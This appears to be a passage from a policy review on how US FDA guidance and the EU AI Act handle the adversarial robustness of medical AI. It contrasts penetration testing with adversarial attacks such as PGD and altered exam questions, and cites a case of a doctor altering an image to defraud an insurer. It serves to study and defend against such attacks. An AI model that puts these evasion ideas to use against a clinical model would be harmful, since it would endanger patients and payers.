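The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, in the United States. Its main document on the subject, the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), recommends what a manufacturer should submit when it applies to sell a device that uses AI, from a description of the training data to plans for monitoring performance after sale.

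About three of the more than 50 pages in the FDA's draft guidance cover cybersecurity. The draft lists model evasion, in which someone crafts an input to deceive the model, among the threats to consider. It does not prescribe a perturbation budget, an attack to test against or a minimum robust accuracy. It is also not binding. The FDA says that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

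The FDA does not seem to have issued a final version of the draft. It put the final version on its "B-list" for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. According to *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, this list is for documents that the agency means to publish if resources permit. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the head of the FDA's device centre still planned to issue the final version.

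The FDA also has general guidance on the cybersecurity of medical devices, with or without AI, which it revised in February 2026. A 2023 law makes some of the underlying cybersecurity duties compulsory for devices that can connect to the internet. The guidance recommends a threat model and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. It also recommends that manufacturers report how independent the testers were, what they tested, how, and for how long.

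These are nearly the same disclosures that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues ask for. However, penetration testers usually look for ways into the software, such as a weak password or an unprotected connection. A dermatologist who submits an altered photograph through the normal upload page doesn't need one, so a manufacturer could carry out a thorough penetration test without ever running PGD on the classifier.

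In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI, including chatbots, and asked for comments. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper is not even draft guidance, and it starts from the view that nobody can test every input a generative AI device might receive. The FDA is therefore considering an approach modelled on the training of clinicians. A device would first undergo benchmark tests of its knowledge, safety and communication, and the manufacturer would then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions.

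Nobody can test every input, so a worst-case search uses the model's replies to look for inputs that make it fail. Exam results are the kind of evidence that attacks undermine most easily, as Pan and colleagues showed by altering exam questions that models had answered correctly. Some of the alterations were unfair, but a competency test without an attacker would have missed the failures that the fair ones caused.

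Another US rule, HTI-1, covers software that uses predictions to support clinical decisions. Xian and colleagues note that it focuses on transparency and lacks detailed robustness requirements.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article treats robustness mainly as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and requires manufacturers to take measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

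The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". This phrase clearly covers an intruder who breaks into a hospital network, but it may not cover a doctor who is entitled to submit images to an insurer's model and alters one of them, as in the fraud that Finlayson and colleagues described.

An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for such devices would apply from August 2027. Talluri's date of August 2026 was the original one for other high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying both dates, to August 2028 at the latest for devices.

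The Act sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on how a manufacturer interprets "robustness". In 2025, Xian and colleagues published two example specifications that show how far interpretations can differ. One is for the pharmacy chatbot and the other is for a system that drafts reports on MRI scans. The MRI system should cope with images from the four largest scanner manufacturers, differences in contrast and resolution, common artefacts and the order in which signs of disease appear. The two specifications share only four kinds of test: long conversations, specialised vocabulary, reworded or mistyped instructions, and off-topic requests.

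Different products reasonably need different tests, but the greater difficulty is that researchers use "robustness" in several senses, so manufacturers could test the same product differently and all report on its robustness. One manufacturer of the scan system could add random noise to 1,000 images and report that accuracy fell from 90% to 88%. Another could attack the same system with PGD and report 0% accuracy. A third could use smoothing and certify a correct answer on 40% of the images, within a radius too small to matter to a radiologist.

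Article 13 of the Act helps hospitals somewhat by requiring the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested. The first manufacturer must therefore report its 88%, but the article does not require testing with an adaptive attack or any other particular attack. Talluri's package can label each result with the relevant clause of Article 15, but the label cannot show that the result is good enough, because the Act does not define "appropriate".
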